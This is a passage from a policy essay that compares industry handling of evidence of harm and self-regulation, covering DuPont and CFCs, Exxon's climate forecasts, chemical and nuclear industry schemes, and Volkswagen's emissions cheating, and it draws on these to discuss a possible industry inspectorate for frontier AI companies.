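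DuPont was therefore betting on a better but uncertain business. Electronics companies switched to cleaning with water or to processes that needed no cleaning, instead of waiting for a new DuPont chemical. Congress taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs and restricted some substitutes that also damage ozone, though less than CFCs do.

The timing of DuPont's research supports a commercial motive. The company stopped spending on substitutes in the early 1980s, and its research spending in this business did not reach the company's average until 1988, after the treaty had guaranteed demand. Its pricing is evidence against this motive, at least in the short term. DuPont did not raise its prices when the treaty made CFCs scarce, and said it wanted to keep customers for the new products.

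### The cost of alternatives

Outsiders could measure ozone, but they could not easily find out how soon DuPont could replace CFCs or at what price. The company knew much more about this than they did, and its answers changed with its interests. According to Brigitte Smith, it argued before 1986 that no effective substitutes existed for refrigeration or electronics. While governments were negotiating the treaty, it said it had substitutes or could develop them. Later it said they were not ready for every use, and it was still making CFCs in 1995.

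Some of these shifts reflected real progress in the laboratory. But in January 1990 DuPont testified that ending CFC production by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, which collects such industry warnings. In October 1991 DuPont adopted 1996 as its own target, the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported.

The makers of leaded petrol had likewise told the 1925 conference that nothing else would work. A regulator with excellent evidence of harm may still hesitate if the only estimate of the cost of acting comes from the seller. In 1986, the ozone-depleting gas industry admitted that it could develop substitutes within five years, which greatly strengthened the argument for a phase-out.

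### Exxon's climate projections

Exxon scientists began briefing their managers on global warming in the late 1970s. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) reviewed 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers by the company's scientists to check the accuracy of their forecasts. Twelve of these, dated 1977 to 2003, contained a total of 16 usable temperature projections. Twelve of the projections came from models that the company's scientists had built or run, usually with academics.

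Supran and colleagues compared each projection with the temperatures that followed, up to 2019. They compared projected and actual warming per decade, and then warming for a given increase in greenhouse gases. The second comparison kept a good climate model from failing just because someone had guessed future emissions wrongly. A projection passed if its difference from the observations was within the margin of error.

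| Test | Passed, counting every projection | Passed, counting each graph or table once |
|---|---|---|
| Warming per decade | 10 of 16 (63%) | 10 of 12 (83%) |
| Warming for a given rise in greenhouse gases | 12 of 16 (75%) | 9 of 12 (75%) |

On average, the company's scientists projected warming of 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade. Eighteen academic and government projections from roughly the same period averaged 0.19 ± 0.03°C.

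The pass rates slightly overstate accuracy, because a forecast with a wide margin of error passes more easily. Supran and colleagues therefore also calculated a skill score, where 100% is a perfect forecast and 0% is no better than assuming the temperature will not change. The company's projections averaged 67% and the independent ones 69%. The forecasts that NASA's James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66% for warming over time.

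Exxon's scientists therefore knew roughly as much as outsiders, but not more. Five of the 12 documents were peer-reviewed papers, and one of those papers contained the best-scoring projection. In 1985, a government could have found a good forecast of global warming without Exxon's files.

Exxon's files contained evidence that its own experts agreed with those outside the company. A 1982 briefing that included one of the forecasts was marked as proprietary and for authorised company use only. Legislators who heard Exxon call the science too uncertain would have given that argument much less weight if they had read the briefing.

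### What the company said in public

An internal Exxon memo of 1988 proposed to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. Supran and colleagues set later public statements by the company and its chief executives against the work of its scientists:

| Question | Company scientists | Public statement |
|---|---|---|
| Are climate models any use? | Their forecasts ruled out the possibility of no human-caused warming | 1999: projections rest on "completely unproven climate models" or "sheer speculation" |
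| When will human-caused warming be detectable? | Around 2000, give or take five years | 2004: scientific uncertainties still limit any objective measure of the human role |
| How much warmer is it at 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide than at 450? | 1.3°C (1982 projection) | 2015: "We do not really know" |

The company's scientists did report uncertainty, of about 21% either way, but independent researchers reported a similar 16%.

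ExxonMobil denies that it misled people, and it denies wrongdoing in court. The research it published is a fair answer to the charge that it buried its findings, but a weaker answer to the charge that it disputed evidence in bad faith, because that research is part of what makes its public statements look insincere. Two of the three researchers have helped plaintiffs in climate lawsuits as experts, but most of their evidence is published forecasts and archived documents that others can check.

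Other companies besides Exxon also disputed the science. In 1989 the National Association of Manufacturers set up the Global Climate Coalition, whose founding members came from coal, oil, electricity and car companies. The Intercept (2022) links its creation to the Montreal Protocol, which had made companies that emit greenhouse gases fear they would be regulated next. According to *Advocating inaction* (Brulle, 2022), the coalition contested climate science, commissioned economic studies, ran public relations campaigns and lobbied politicians.

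The coalition spent between $500,000 and $2 million a year, according to Grist, and disbanded in 2002. Over 12 years that comes to $24 million at most, shared among some of the largest industries in the world. DuPont's investment in substitutes was over 20 times as large.

### The lawsuits in late 2026

American states, cities and counties are suing oil companies for misleading the public. Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and Suncor Energy in 2018, and the companies have taken the case to the US Supreme Court. They argue that federal law rules out such claims, and the Trump administration supports them. The companies say nearly 60 state and local governments have brought similar suits, according to Claims Journal's *Facing Climate Lawsuits, Big Oil Again Turns to Supreme Court* (2026). A ruling for the companies could end many of these suits.

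The justices heard the case on 5 October 2026. Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Splinters in an Important Climate Case*, considered the outcome uncertain. Justice Samuel Alito, who owns shares in other oil companies, is not taking part, which leaves eight justices. A tie would let the Colorado court's decision against the companies stand.

Other cases are moving ahead in the meantime. On 2 November an Oregon court allowed most of Multnomah County's $51 billion claim to proceed (Multnomah County, 2026). The judge reasoned that the county was suing over alleged deception, and that emissions were relevant only to how the deception led to damage. *New Documents Add to Evidence in Climate Deception Case Against ExxonMobil* (Kusnetz, 2026) reports that the Massachusetts attorney general has filed previously undisclosed ExxonMobil documents.

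Even a complete victory for Multnomah County would barely change the sum that the companies faced in 1988. Discounted at 8% a year, $51 billion paid in 2026 would have been worth about $2.7 billion in 1988, and the many companies the county is suing would presumably share the bill.

### Other differences between the two cases

Profit exposure is only one of several things that separate CFCs from fossil fuels:

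| | CFCs | Fossil fuels |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to change | Fewer than six major producers, and their customers | Coal, oil, gas, electricity and car companies, and most of the economy |
| Substitutes | Known by the early 1980s, and a small part of the price of a refrigerator | Would replace the industry's main product |
| Visibility of the harm | A sudden "hole" in 1985 | A gradual trend, hard to tell from natural variation until about 1995 |
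| Gain from regulation | A new market for the leading producers | Little for companies that mainly sold oil or coal |

The cost of substitutes probably mattered most, partly because it affected so many other people. If CFCs made up 1% of a refrigerator's price, a substitute costing five times as much would raise that price by 4%, and few customers would fight a treaty over that. Maxwell and Briscoe warned in 1997 that climate policy would not have such favourable conditions.

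Sunstein (2008), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, offers a rival explanation that concerns governments more than companies. He argues that the United States joined the ozone treaty because it expected the benefits to exceed the costs, and rejected the Kyoto climate treaty because it expected the reverse. Magraw (2008) objects that this understates how many more activities cause climate change than ozone depletion. Sunstein's explanation also overlaps with the one based on profit, because industries supplied some of the cost estimates governments relied on.

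Comparing DuPont with Exxon cannot separate these influences, since nearly all of them point the same way. Comparisons within the ozone case are more useful. DuPont had little at stake financially both when it led the resistance and when it backed the treaty. The evidence, the threat of strict American rules and the prospect of profit from substitutes had changed in between. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* groups ozone with tobacco and climate change as cases in which industry denied the harm to delay regulation, but this describes DuPont well only until 1986.

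European producers had the same evidence as DuPont but more profit at stake, because their governments still allowed CFCs in aerosols. They accepted limits later than DuPont did, and only at levels that left room for growth. The profit at stake could explain this, although their suspicion that DuPont was secretly ahead in developing substitutes could also have played a part.

DuPont's handling of PFOA also fits this pattern. The annual profit that its managers thought depended on PFOA in 1984 was at least five times what CFCs earned. But outsiders weren't measuring PFOA, and that could explain DuPont's secrecy just as well.

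The profit at stake therefore seems a reasonable guide to how long a company will keep disputing a harm that others can measure, provided the estimate includes what the company could earn from a replacement as well as what it would lose. It is a poor guide to whether a company will resist at first. Managers in one division still depended on a product worth 2% of sales, and disputing a theory cost them very little.

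## Chemical plants and nuclear power: two industries that inspected themselves

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Unlike a theory about the ozone layer, which a chemical company could dispute for years, this disaster was undeniable. The American nuclear industry had already had its own disaster in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down.

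Both industries set up schemes to police themselves. The nuclear industry sent inspectors into every plant. For about its first 15 years, the chemical industry's scheme relied on companies to grade themselves, and members' plants polluted more than similar plants outside it.

### A code without inspectors

By 1990 only 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30% a decade earlier. In polls, most people who did not live near a plant saw no difference between chemical companies, so careful companies shared the blame for careless ones. In 1989 the main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

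The programme had six codes with more than 100 practices, on matters such as pollution, worker safety and emergency planning. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the codes told companies what to set up but gave no targets for results. The pollution code asked for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, so a company could comply with a small reduction, such as using less office paper.

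Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the form. No outsider had to check the assessment. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member but had never done so, partly because antitrust law limits the penalties that competitors can impose on each other.

Responsible Care also committed members to report chemical hazards promptly to officials and the public. King and Lenox use DuPont as their example of a company with strong reasons to join. Yet DuPont continued to withhold its PFOA results from the EPA throughout the 1990s.

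### Testing the scheme against a public register

Using the national register of toxic releases, which dates from 1987, King and Lenox followed 3,606 chemical factories, belonging to about 1,500 companies, until 1996. They compared members with non-members in four steps:

1. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that one pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.
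2. For each branch of the industry and each year, they estimated how much a factory of a given size would typically emit.
3. They scored each factory by how far it was above or below that estimate.
4. They averaged the scores for each company and tracked how the averages changed.

Companies that joined the scheme started out dirtier than others of the same size in the same branch of the industry, and they improved more slowly afterwards. The difference in yearly improvement was small, about a tenth of a standard deviation. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself, a test that depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period. They are therefore cautious about saying that the scheme did harm, though they are more confident that it didn't help.

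Total toxic emissions from the industry fell by nearly half over the period. But after 1990 the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among companies outside Responsible Care and only about two among members. King and Lenox suggest that the scheme may have turned public attention towards non-members. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

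Companies also choose whether to join, which can distort the results. If those that find pollution hardest to cut join to get help, the scheme will look worse than it is. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) addresses this by looking for reasons to join that are unrelated to the plant being measured. Suppose that local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining then costs Dow less, so its Louisiana plant is more likely to join too, although nothing has changed in Louisiana. Comparing plants that joined for such reasons with plants that stayed out gives a fairer estimate of the effect of membership.

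The study covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average, enough to offset nearly four years of the roughly 4% annual decline across all the plants.

The direction of the effect is more certain than its exact size. The method assumes that what Dow learns in New Jersey does not help it in Louisiana, which seems doubtful for a company with a central engineering staff. In an earlier working paper with the same title, which covered fewer plants, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found increases of 7% to 9% in pollution per employee, and only in some versions of the analysis. They did not find in either paper that members cut pollution more than non-members on average.

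### Joining for cover

King and Lenox argue that joining a safety scheme can make a company pollute more because the shared badge shields it from public pressure. Without a badge, each company responds to that pressure in its own way, and outsiders can learn something from the differences. When careful and careless companies display the same badge, campaigners and regulators find it harder to identify the careless ones. A careless company can also cite its membership after an accident as evidence that it was not negligent. It therefore gains more from joining than a clean company does, and once the pressure has eased, it has less reason to spend money on cleaning up.

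A badge that any company can have also interferes with the unravelling that Grossman described, because a clean company's claim to be clean now sounds like every other company's.

The scheme did protect the industry's reputation. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King's study of American chemical companies, found that the damage one company's accident did to others grew after a major crisis and shrank once the industry had formed its self-regulatory body. Unlike a fishing community that regulates itself, which has to preserve the fish, a trade association can protect its members' reputation without reducing their pollution.

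The best evidence for the scheme comes from accident data. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants a year, a 69% fall. A second method, which matched members' plants with similar ones outside the scheme, gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year, or about 15% from the same starting point.

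The same two researchers found that members had fewer accidents but more pollution. The most likely reason is that an explosion can kill a company's own workers, wreck its equipment and make the news, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours, who may never notice.

### What outside certification changed

The association tightened the scheme in stages. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, describe a voluntary peer review, starting in 1996, that did not check a factory's emissions or whether it was breaking the law. In 2002 the association announced compulsory certification by independent auditors. It launched this system in 2005 and gave members until the end of 2007 to complete their audits.

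Certification had no discernible effect on emissions, according to *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019). The study compared members' plants with others before and after certification was introduced, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect.

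The auditors checked management systems, so a heavy polluter could pass if it had a procedure for setting and reviewing targets, however strict the auditors it hired. Certification also had less to add because, by 2002, government rules already required 75% of the activities in the original programme, up from 13% in 1988.

The scheme is still running. According to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025), nearly 1,200 facilities owned by members undergo outside audits, and members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. The 6% cut is hard to interpret without the equivalent figure for non-members, who improved faster than members in the 1990s.

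### Inspectors from other power stations

The nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, within months of the Three Mile Island accident. Every company licensed to run or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to it ever since. INPO describes its methods in a chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses the plants.

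In 2010 the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) was inspecting each site every two years, and a team spent about two weeks there. A team has about 20 people, many of them on loan from other operators. Inspectors who run reactors know where problems are easily missed, and they take ideas back to their own plants. INPO expected to borrow about 650 people for short assignments in 2025, in addition to about 375 permanent and loaned staff.

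The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) gives each plant a written report and a numerical grade. At a conference, the chief executives of the operating companies see how all the plants compare, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report*. A chief executive with a poor grade has to face peers who know exactly what it means. If a company still does not respond, INPO can go to the company's board of directors and eventually suspend its membership.

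The NRC gives these steps much of their force. Joseph Rees, the political scientist who wrote the main study of INPO, called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO's standards go beyond the law, but when it finds that an operator has broken federal rules and not reported it, INPO promises to make sure the NRC finds out. King and Lenox report that INPO has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

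### Insurance and shared losses

Inspection results also affect what a company pays for insurance. Members of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the operators own jointly, have told INPO to send the insurer their inspection reports. Devanney, a blogger and harsh critic of the NRC, argues that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He adds that the federal Price-Anderson Act had already made the operators insure one another by requiring them to share the cost of a large accident at any one plant.

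Sharing losses changes what a company cares about. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 22 companies run one plant each, each plant has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a $10 billion accident, and all 22 companies split the cost of any accident equally.

| Expected yearly cost to one company | If each pays for its own accidents | If all share equally |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents at its own plant | $10 million | $0.45 million |
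| Accidents at the other 21 plants | $0 | $9.5 million |

Shared insurance cuts by 95% a company's financial incentive to make its own plant safe, a problem economists call moral hazard. But the sharing also gives the company a $9.5 million stake in the safety of everyone else's plants, which is a good reason to lend them inspectors. Without the inspections, shared insurance could easily make plants less safe.

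After Three Mile Island, nuclear operators believed that another serious accident anywhere could turn the public and the government against every reactor in the country. Each company's survival therefore depended on the worst-run plant in the industry, a situation Rees described in the title of his 1994 book, *Hostages of Each Other*. Chemical companies also shared a reputation, but no single accident was likely to close them all.

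There were also few operators, and most did not compete for customers, so they lost little by helping a weak plant. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* counts 26 operating companies in the United States at the time of a 2011 report on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, and INPO now has 22 members. Because there were so few of them, the nuclear companies could hold each other to a standard, just as a small number of tobacco companies had been able to keep each other silent. They had reason to do so because an accident at one plant would seriously harm them all, and they could not hope to hide it.

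### Peach Bottom and Davis-Besse

Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, was a test of how much pressure INPO could apply. In December 1984 INPO found "clear evidence of declining performance" there and described the problems as longstanding, according to the *Peach Bottom chronology* compiled by TMIA, a local campaign group. The next year an NRC inspector saw an operator dozing at the controls. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's leaders a damning report, and in 1988 the president and chairman left.

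INPO's inspections had detected the decline more than two years before the shutdown, but its private pressure did not work until the NRC had closed the plant. In the meantime, people living nearby had no access to INPO's findings.

At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, both INPO and the NRC missed corrosion that had been going on for years. In March 2002 workers discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a steel lining about a centimetre thick to hold in the pressure. The NRC had let the plant postpone an inspection shutdown by several weeks. In 2006 the operator admitted that employees had misled the NRC about the condition of the lid, and agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution.

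Peer inspectors depend heavily on what a plant's staff show and tell them. INPO argues that its reports must therefore stay confidential, because staff would be less frank if outsiders could use their words against them. But staff who are willing to mislead the regulator may well mislead peer inspectors too.

### What the regulator sees and what the public sees

The Critical Mass Energy Project, an anti-nuclear campaign group, asked the NRC for INPO's reports on safety incidents. INPO had given them to the agency voluntarily, on condition that they stayed confidential. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the government could withhold information a company had volunteered if the company would not normally make it public. The court reasoned that companies would otherwise stop volunteering it. The court left in place a stricter test for withholding information that companies had to hand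 over, so a company could get more secrecy by volunteering a document than by waiting for an order.

The two industries ended up with very different arrangements:

| Evidence | Can the regulator see it? | Can the public see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical companies' assessments of themselves | No | No |
| Factories' toxic emissions | Yes | Yes |
| INPO's reports on individual plants | In part | No |
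| The NRC's own inspection reports | Yes | Mostly |

INPO gives the NRC some of its data and general documents, and NRC staff can watch an inspection if the operator agrees. This may be enough for a regulator that has its own inspectors and can close a plant. But the public cannot check INPO's grades, and it needs a way to notice when the regulator is too lenient, as the NRC was with Davis-Besse.

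Academics used public emissions data to discover that Responsible Care was not reducing pollution. They could test this only for chemicals on the emissions register, which did not include PFOA at the time. Nobody can run a similar test on INPO because every operator joined at once, so there are no non-members to compare with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger mention this as a general problem for schemes in concentrated industries.

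Rees judged INPO highly successful, and the industry's record has improved. INPO reports that the typical plant is now available to produce more than 93% of its maximum output, and that radiation doses to workers and industrial accidents are near their lowest levels ever. Emergency reactor shutdowns reached record lows for two years before rising in late 2023 and early 2024. But operators also had other reasons to improve, because the NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and they lose money whenever a reactor is idle. It is therefore uncertain how much credit INPO deserves.

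### An inspectorate for AI companies

The nearest thing to INPO in frontier AI is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* says that the first year of sharing led to concrete safety improvements, but gives no examples.

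The agreement covers only one of INPO's functions, the exchange of lessons between operators. The Forum's account of it mentions no inspections, grades or penalties. Elon Musk's xAI had not joined the Forum by April 2026, and no Chinese company is on its membership list.

The Forum also differs from INPO on reporting to the government. It wants to keep information sharing between companies separate from incident reporting, and warns that companies will share less if sharing triggers a duty to report. That concern is reasonable, and INPO makes a similar argument for confidentiality. But INPO still accepts an obligation to make sure that violations reach the NRC, and its members have kept sharing information for more than 40 years.

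Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, proposes turning the Forum into a regulator with legal powers. He bases the proposal on FINRA, through which more than 3,000 American brokerage firms regulate themselves under government supervision. Congress would create a supervising agency and require every AI company above a certain size to join the Forum. The Forum would write safety rules, subject to the agency's approval, and could fine a company or suspend a model. Under one example rule, a company would have to run further tests before releasing a model that scored above a set level on a test of biological risk.

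Compulsory membership would stop a company from gaining an advantage by staying out. Legal backing would also solve the antitrust problem that made Responsible Care so lenient. Minor rule changes could take effect at once, which matters in a field where tests go out of date within months.

A second proposal relies on insurance. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurers are most likely to reduce harm when managers tend to underestimate the danger of a rare catastrophe that their company could not afford. He thinks frontier AI fits this description. He recommends a single specialised insurer for catastrophic risks, preferably owned jointly by the developers, and expects that governments would have to make this insurance compulsory. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund the research.

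Thomas is more sceptical about insurance. Private insurers cover a nuclear plant for only $500 million, less than they provide for a single airliner. Computer security is probably a closer comparison to AI. Insurers there struggled for decades because companies kept their data private and the risks changed quickly. They have recently made progress, mainly by insisting on basic precautions such as prompt software updates, but these would be of limited use against a danger that only the most advanced AI models pose.

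### Objections

Thomas accepts that there is a real risk of the companies controlling their own regulator, and that a body with perhaps a dozen powerful members would need independent directors and whistleblower protection. He argues that companies already influence AI policy through private lobbying, and that a formal process would at least be public. He also thinks a dozen companies are easier to watch than FINRA's thousands of members, among which the fraudster Bernie Madoff hid.

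Competition is a harder problem. A reactor operator could lend its best engineers to a struggling plant in another state because the two companies had separate customers. AI companies sell to the same customers, and an engineer who inspected a rival's model would learn trade secrets. The engineer would also learn which company was ahead, and in Ding's model that knowledge can make a rival speed up. A permanent inspection staff would reduce the problem, but it would lack some of the up-to-date expertise that makes INPO's teams effective.

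Thomas's example also applies only when a company wants to release a model. A company could use a model internally for months without trying to release it. INPO's inspectors, by contrast, visit plants that are already running.

The NRC also backed INPO from the start. The United States has no agency with comparable power over AI models, although some states now require companies to report serious incidents. If the Forum adopted codes and a badge before such an agency existed, it would resemble Responsible Care in the 1990s. Outsiders might also find it harder to tell whether the Forum was working. The law made every large chemical factory publish its emissions, whether or not its owner had joined Responsible Care, but AI companies publish nothing so easy to compare.

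## Diesel cars and factory audits: who measures the pollution

Chemical factories reported their own figures to the public emissions register, so the value of those figures depended on who took the measurements and who paid for them. Diesel cars and Indian textile factories offer unusually good evidence on this, because independent testers remeasured the same pollution in both cases.

### Volkswagen and the laboratory test

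Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that damage the lungs and help form smog. Most of the people who breathe them in did not buy the car. Governments limit how much NOx a new car may emit, and a model must pass an official test before it goes on sale.

For years the official emissions test took place only in a laboratory, where the car ran through a fixed routine. Volkswagen installed software that detected the test and cut emissions while it lasted, so the same car polluted far more on the road. Regulators call such software a defeat device. According to *Sorting on the Used-Car Market After the Volkswagen Emission Scandal* (2019), US authorities certified one of the engines in 2007 under the strictest NOx limits of the time, but cars with the device emitted up to 40 times the limit.

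The regulator accurately measured the emissions of a Volkswagen car that was not running as it normally did, so Volkswagen did not need to hide the test result.

### Three cars in California

The researchers who exposed Volkswagen hoped to find clean cars. Measurements on European roads had already shown that diesels emitted high levels of NOx. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, wanted to convince European legislators that carmakers could do better, and thought cars sold under the stricter American limits would prove it. This account of ICCT's motive comes from CAFEE (2019), the engine research centre at West Virginia University that did the tests.

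The contract was worth about $69,000, according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). In spring 2013 the team tested three diesel cars in the laboratory and then on the road in California, using portable equipment that measured the exhaust during the drive. Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) reported the results in May 2014. According to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015), one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, which showed that a diesel car could meet it.

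A gap between laboratory and road emissions does not prove fraud. ICCT lists other possible causes, including faulty equipment, poor maintenance, tampering by owners and badly designed tests. Volkswagen began a voluntary recall in December 2014, but its engineers did not admit to California's air regulator that they had used a defeat device until 3 September 2015, nearly 16 months after the university's report. The road tests had exposed the pollution, but Volkswagen explained it only after American regulators had made it clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models for sale.

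The device was on 590,000 vehicles in the United States, according to ICCT's *Real-world versus type-approval NOx and CO2 emissions from diesel cars in Europe* (2017). The US government sued Volkswagen in January 2016 and also opened a criminal investigation (*Imposing Regulation on Advanced Algorithms*, 2020). In 2017 the company pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, or about $7,300 per vehicle, on top of the cost of repairs and buybacks.

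German owners initially got much less. In 2019, German law still did not force Volkswagen to buy back their cars, but in May 2020 the country's highest civil court ruled that a buyer could return the car for a partial refund. In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers of fraud and sentenced two of them to prison.

Outsiders also checked the American repairs. For *On-Road NOx Emissions Evaluation of the Repair Effectiveness for Recalled Volkswagen Group*, Bishop measured the exhaust of passing cars and found that NOx had fallen by 83%, and by 91% among cars that had received the full repair.

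Independent measurement was easy here because anyone can get a car that is on sale. The university's team did not need Volkswagen's permission or its files. It also had a legal limit to compare its readings with, and it knew which gas to look for, unlike the doctors whose patients were drinking PFOA. But outsiders can test a product this way only after it reaches the market. By the time the team drove its three cars, Volkswagen had been selling diesels with the device for years.

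### Why European approval missed it

In Europe, a new car model needs "type approval" before it can go on sale. The European Union sets the emission limits, a testing company runs the test, and national governments oversee the process and enforce the limits. *Colluding against Environmental Regulation* (Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes why this system failed. The official test took place entirely in the laboratory, because results on the road vary with the driver, the traffic and the weather. The EU did not begin changing its procedures to reflect real driving until 2017.

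European officials could have known well before the scandal that diesel cars polluted more on the road than in official tests. In October 2014 the ICCT published road measurements of 15 diesel cars, covering 97 trips and more than 6,400 kilometres (ICCT 2014). Most of the organisations that supplied the European data were taking part in the European Commission's working group on road testing. They knew about the gap, though not necessarily its cause.

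A European Parliament inquiry later found that national governments had failed in their legal duty to monitor the ban on defeat devices. Alé-Chilet and colleagues suggest that governments were reluctant to punish an industry they depended on. In Germany, for example, carmakers employ 11% of manufacturing workers.

The problem went far beyond Volkswagen. ICCT analysed tests of European diesels designed before road testing began, and found "suspicious" NOx levels in 77% to 100% of the results, depending on how it grouped them. ICCT set the threshold for "suspicious" itself, and a high reading does not prove that a car has a defeat device. But because so many cars exceeded the threshold, a regulator could not find the cheats by looking for cars that emitted much more than the others.

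### The carmakers' agreement

German carmakers had also been discussing their exhaust systems with each other. Many larger diesels clean their exhaust by spraying it with a urea solution, sold as AdBlue, which turns NOx into nitrogen and water. The tank for this solution takes up boot space, and the companies wanted it to last between annual services without a refill. A car with a smaller tank had to use less fluid per kilometre, so it emitted more NOx.

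In July 2021 the European Commission ruled that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, had broken competition law by coordinating the development of these systems. The decision, *Case AT.40178* (2021), dates the conduct from June 2009 to October 2014. The companies agreed on tank sizes and how far a car should travel between refills, and shared estimates of how much fluid their cars would use.

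The Commission fined Volkswagen €502 million and BMW about €373 million, a total of €875 million, according to La Prensa Latina's *EU fines BMW and Volkswagen 875 million euros for breaching antitrust rules*. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the agreement to the Commission. Like Liggett among the cigarette companies, Daimler had something to gain by exposing the others, but the competition rules already provided for its reward.

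DieselNet reports that the case concerned cleaning exhaust beyond the legal minimum, and that it was the first EU cartel decision based solely on restricting technical development. The Commission did not find that the companies had agreed to break emission limits. BMW Group says in *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers* that the Commission dropped most of its original charges, and that BMW's own tanks were well above the sizes discussed. The result for the BMW in California is consistent with this, though that car was built for a different market.

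Alé-Chilet and colleagues take a harsher view, because they judge compliance by what a car emits on the road. By that standard, more than 70% of the European diesels in their data broke the NOx limit, and the average car emitted three times the limit. The average fluid tank held 16 litres, about 13 too few. The companies seem to have understood the problem, since an internal report in 2011 stated that the coming limits would require 50% more fluid. But chassis managers preferred small tanks, which were light and cheap and "left enough space for golf bags".

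### Why companies might break a rule together

A carmaker could have fitted a small tank without consulting its rivals. It would have earned more by acting alone, because it could have won customers from rivals whose larger tanks made their cars more expensive and less roomy. Companies that agree to cut pollution controls together give up this advantage, so Alé-Chilet and colleagues conclude that the agreement must reduce the penalties they expect.

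They give three reasons why penalties might fall:

1. When several companies are caught together, they share the blame, and the government may hesitate to punish a whole industry.
2. A rival that is also breaking the rule is less likely to report it.
3. Regulators often decide whom to inspect by comparing companies, and if every tank is small, no tank looks suspicious.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can change a company's decision:

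| For each company | Small tank alone | Small tanks at all three |
|---|---|---|
| Extra profit | €100 million | €60 million |
| Chance of a penalty | 40% | 20% |
| Size of the penalty | €400 million | €250 million |
| Expected penalty | €160 million | €50 million |
| Net result | €60 million loss | €10 million gain |

Alé-Chilet and colleagues built a model of the European car market from 2007 to 2018. They estimated that acting together lowered the three companies' expected penalties by at least €69 million to €345 million in total, and that sharing the blame would have reduced the damage to their reputations by 22% to 43%.

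It is less certain what would have happened without the agreement. The whole industry would have met the limit in one version of the model, but in another it would have broken the limit anyway, and the agreement only made the three companies' cars worse.

The 2026 version of the study estimates the net cost to society at between €1.57 billion and €5.57 billion, after counting the benefits to carmakers and to buyers who got cheaper cars with bigger boots. The Commission fined the carmakers €875 million, little more than half the lowest estimate. The 2024 draft concluded that the fine was enough to make up for the loss, but it gave the fine as €2.7 billion.

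The saving on each car was modest. The study estimates that each extra litre of tank costs €42, and that buyers would pay €231 for the boot space that a large enough tank would take up. For a tank 13 litres too small, that adds up to about €780. With penalties of $7,300 a car, which Volkswagen faced in the United States, a small tank would have been profitable only if the chance of getting caught was below roughly one in eight. European carmakers probably expected much milder treatment. They even kept notes of their meetings, which suggests they weren't worried about competition law either.

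Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues (2022) suggested in a summary of an earlier draft that environmental laws could include fines for joint behaviour. Such fines would directly offset the protection that companies get from acting together, but a regulator would have to prove that companies with similar tanks had coordinated rather than copied one another.

### Garages that compete for customers

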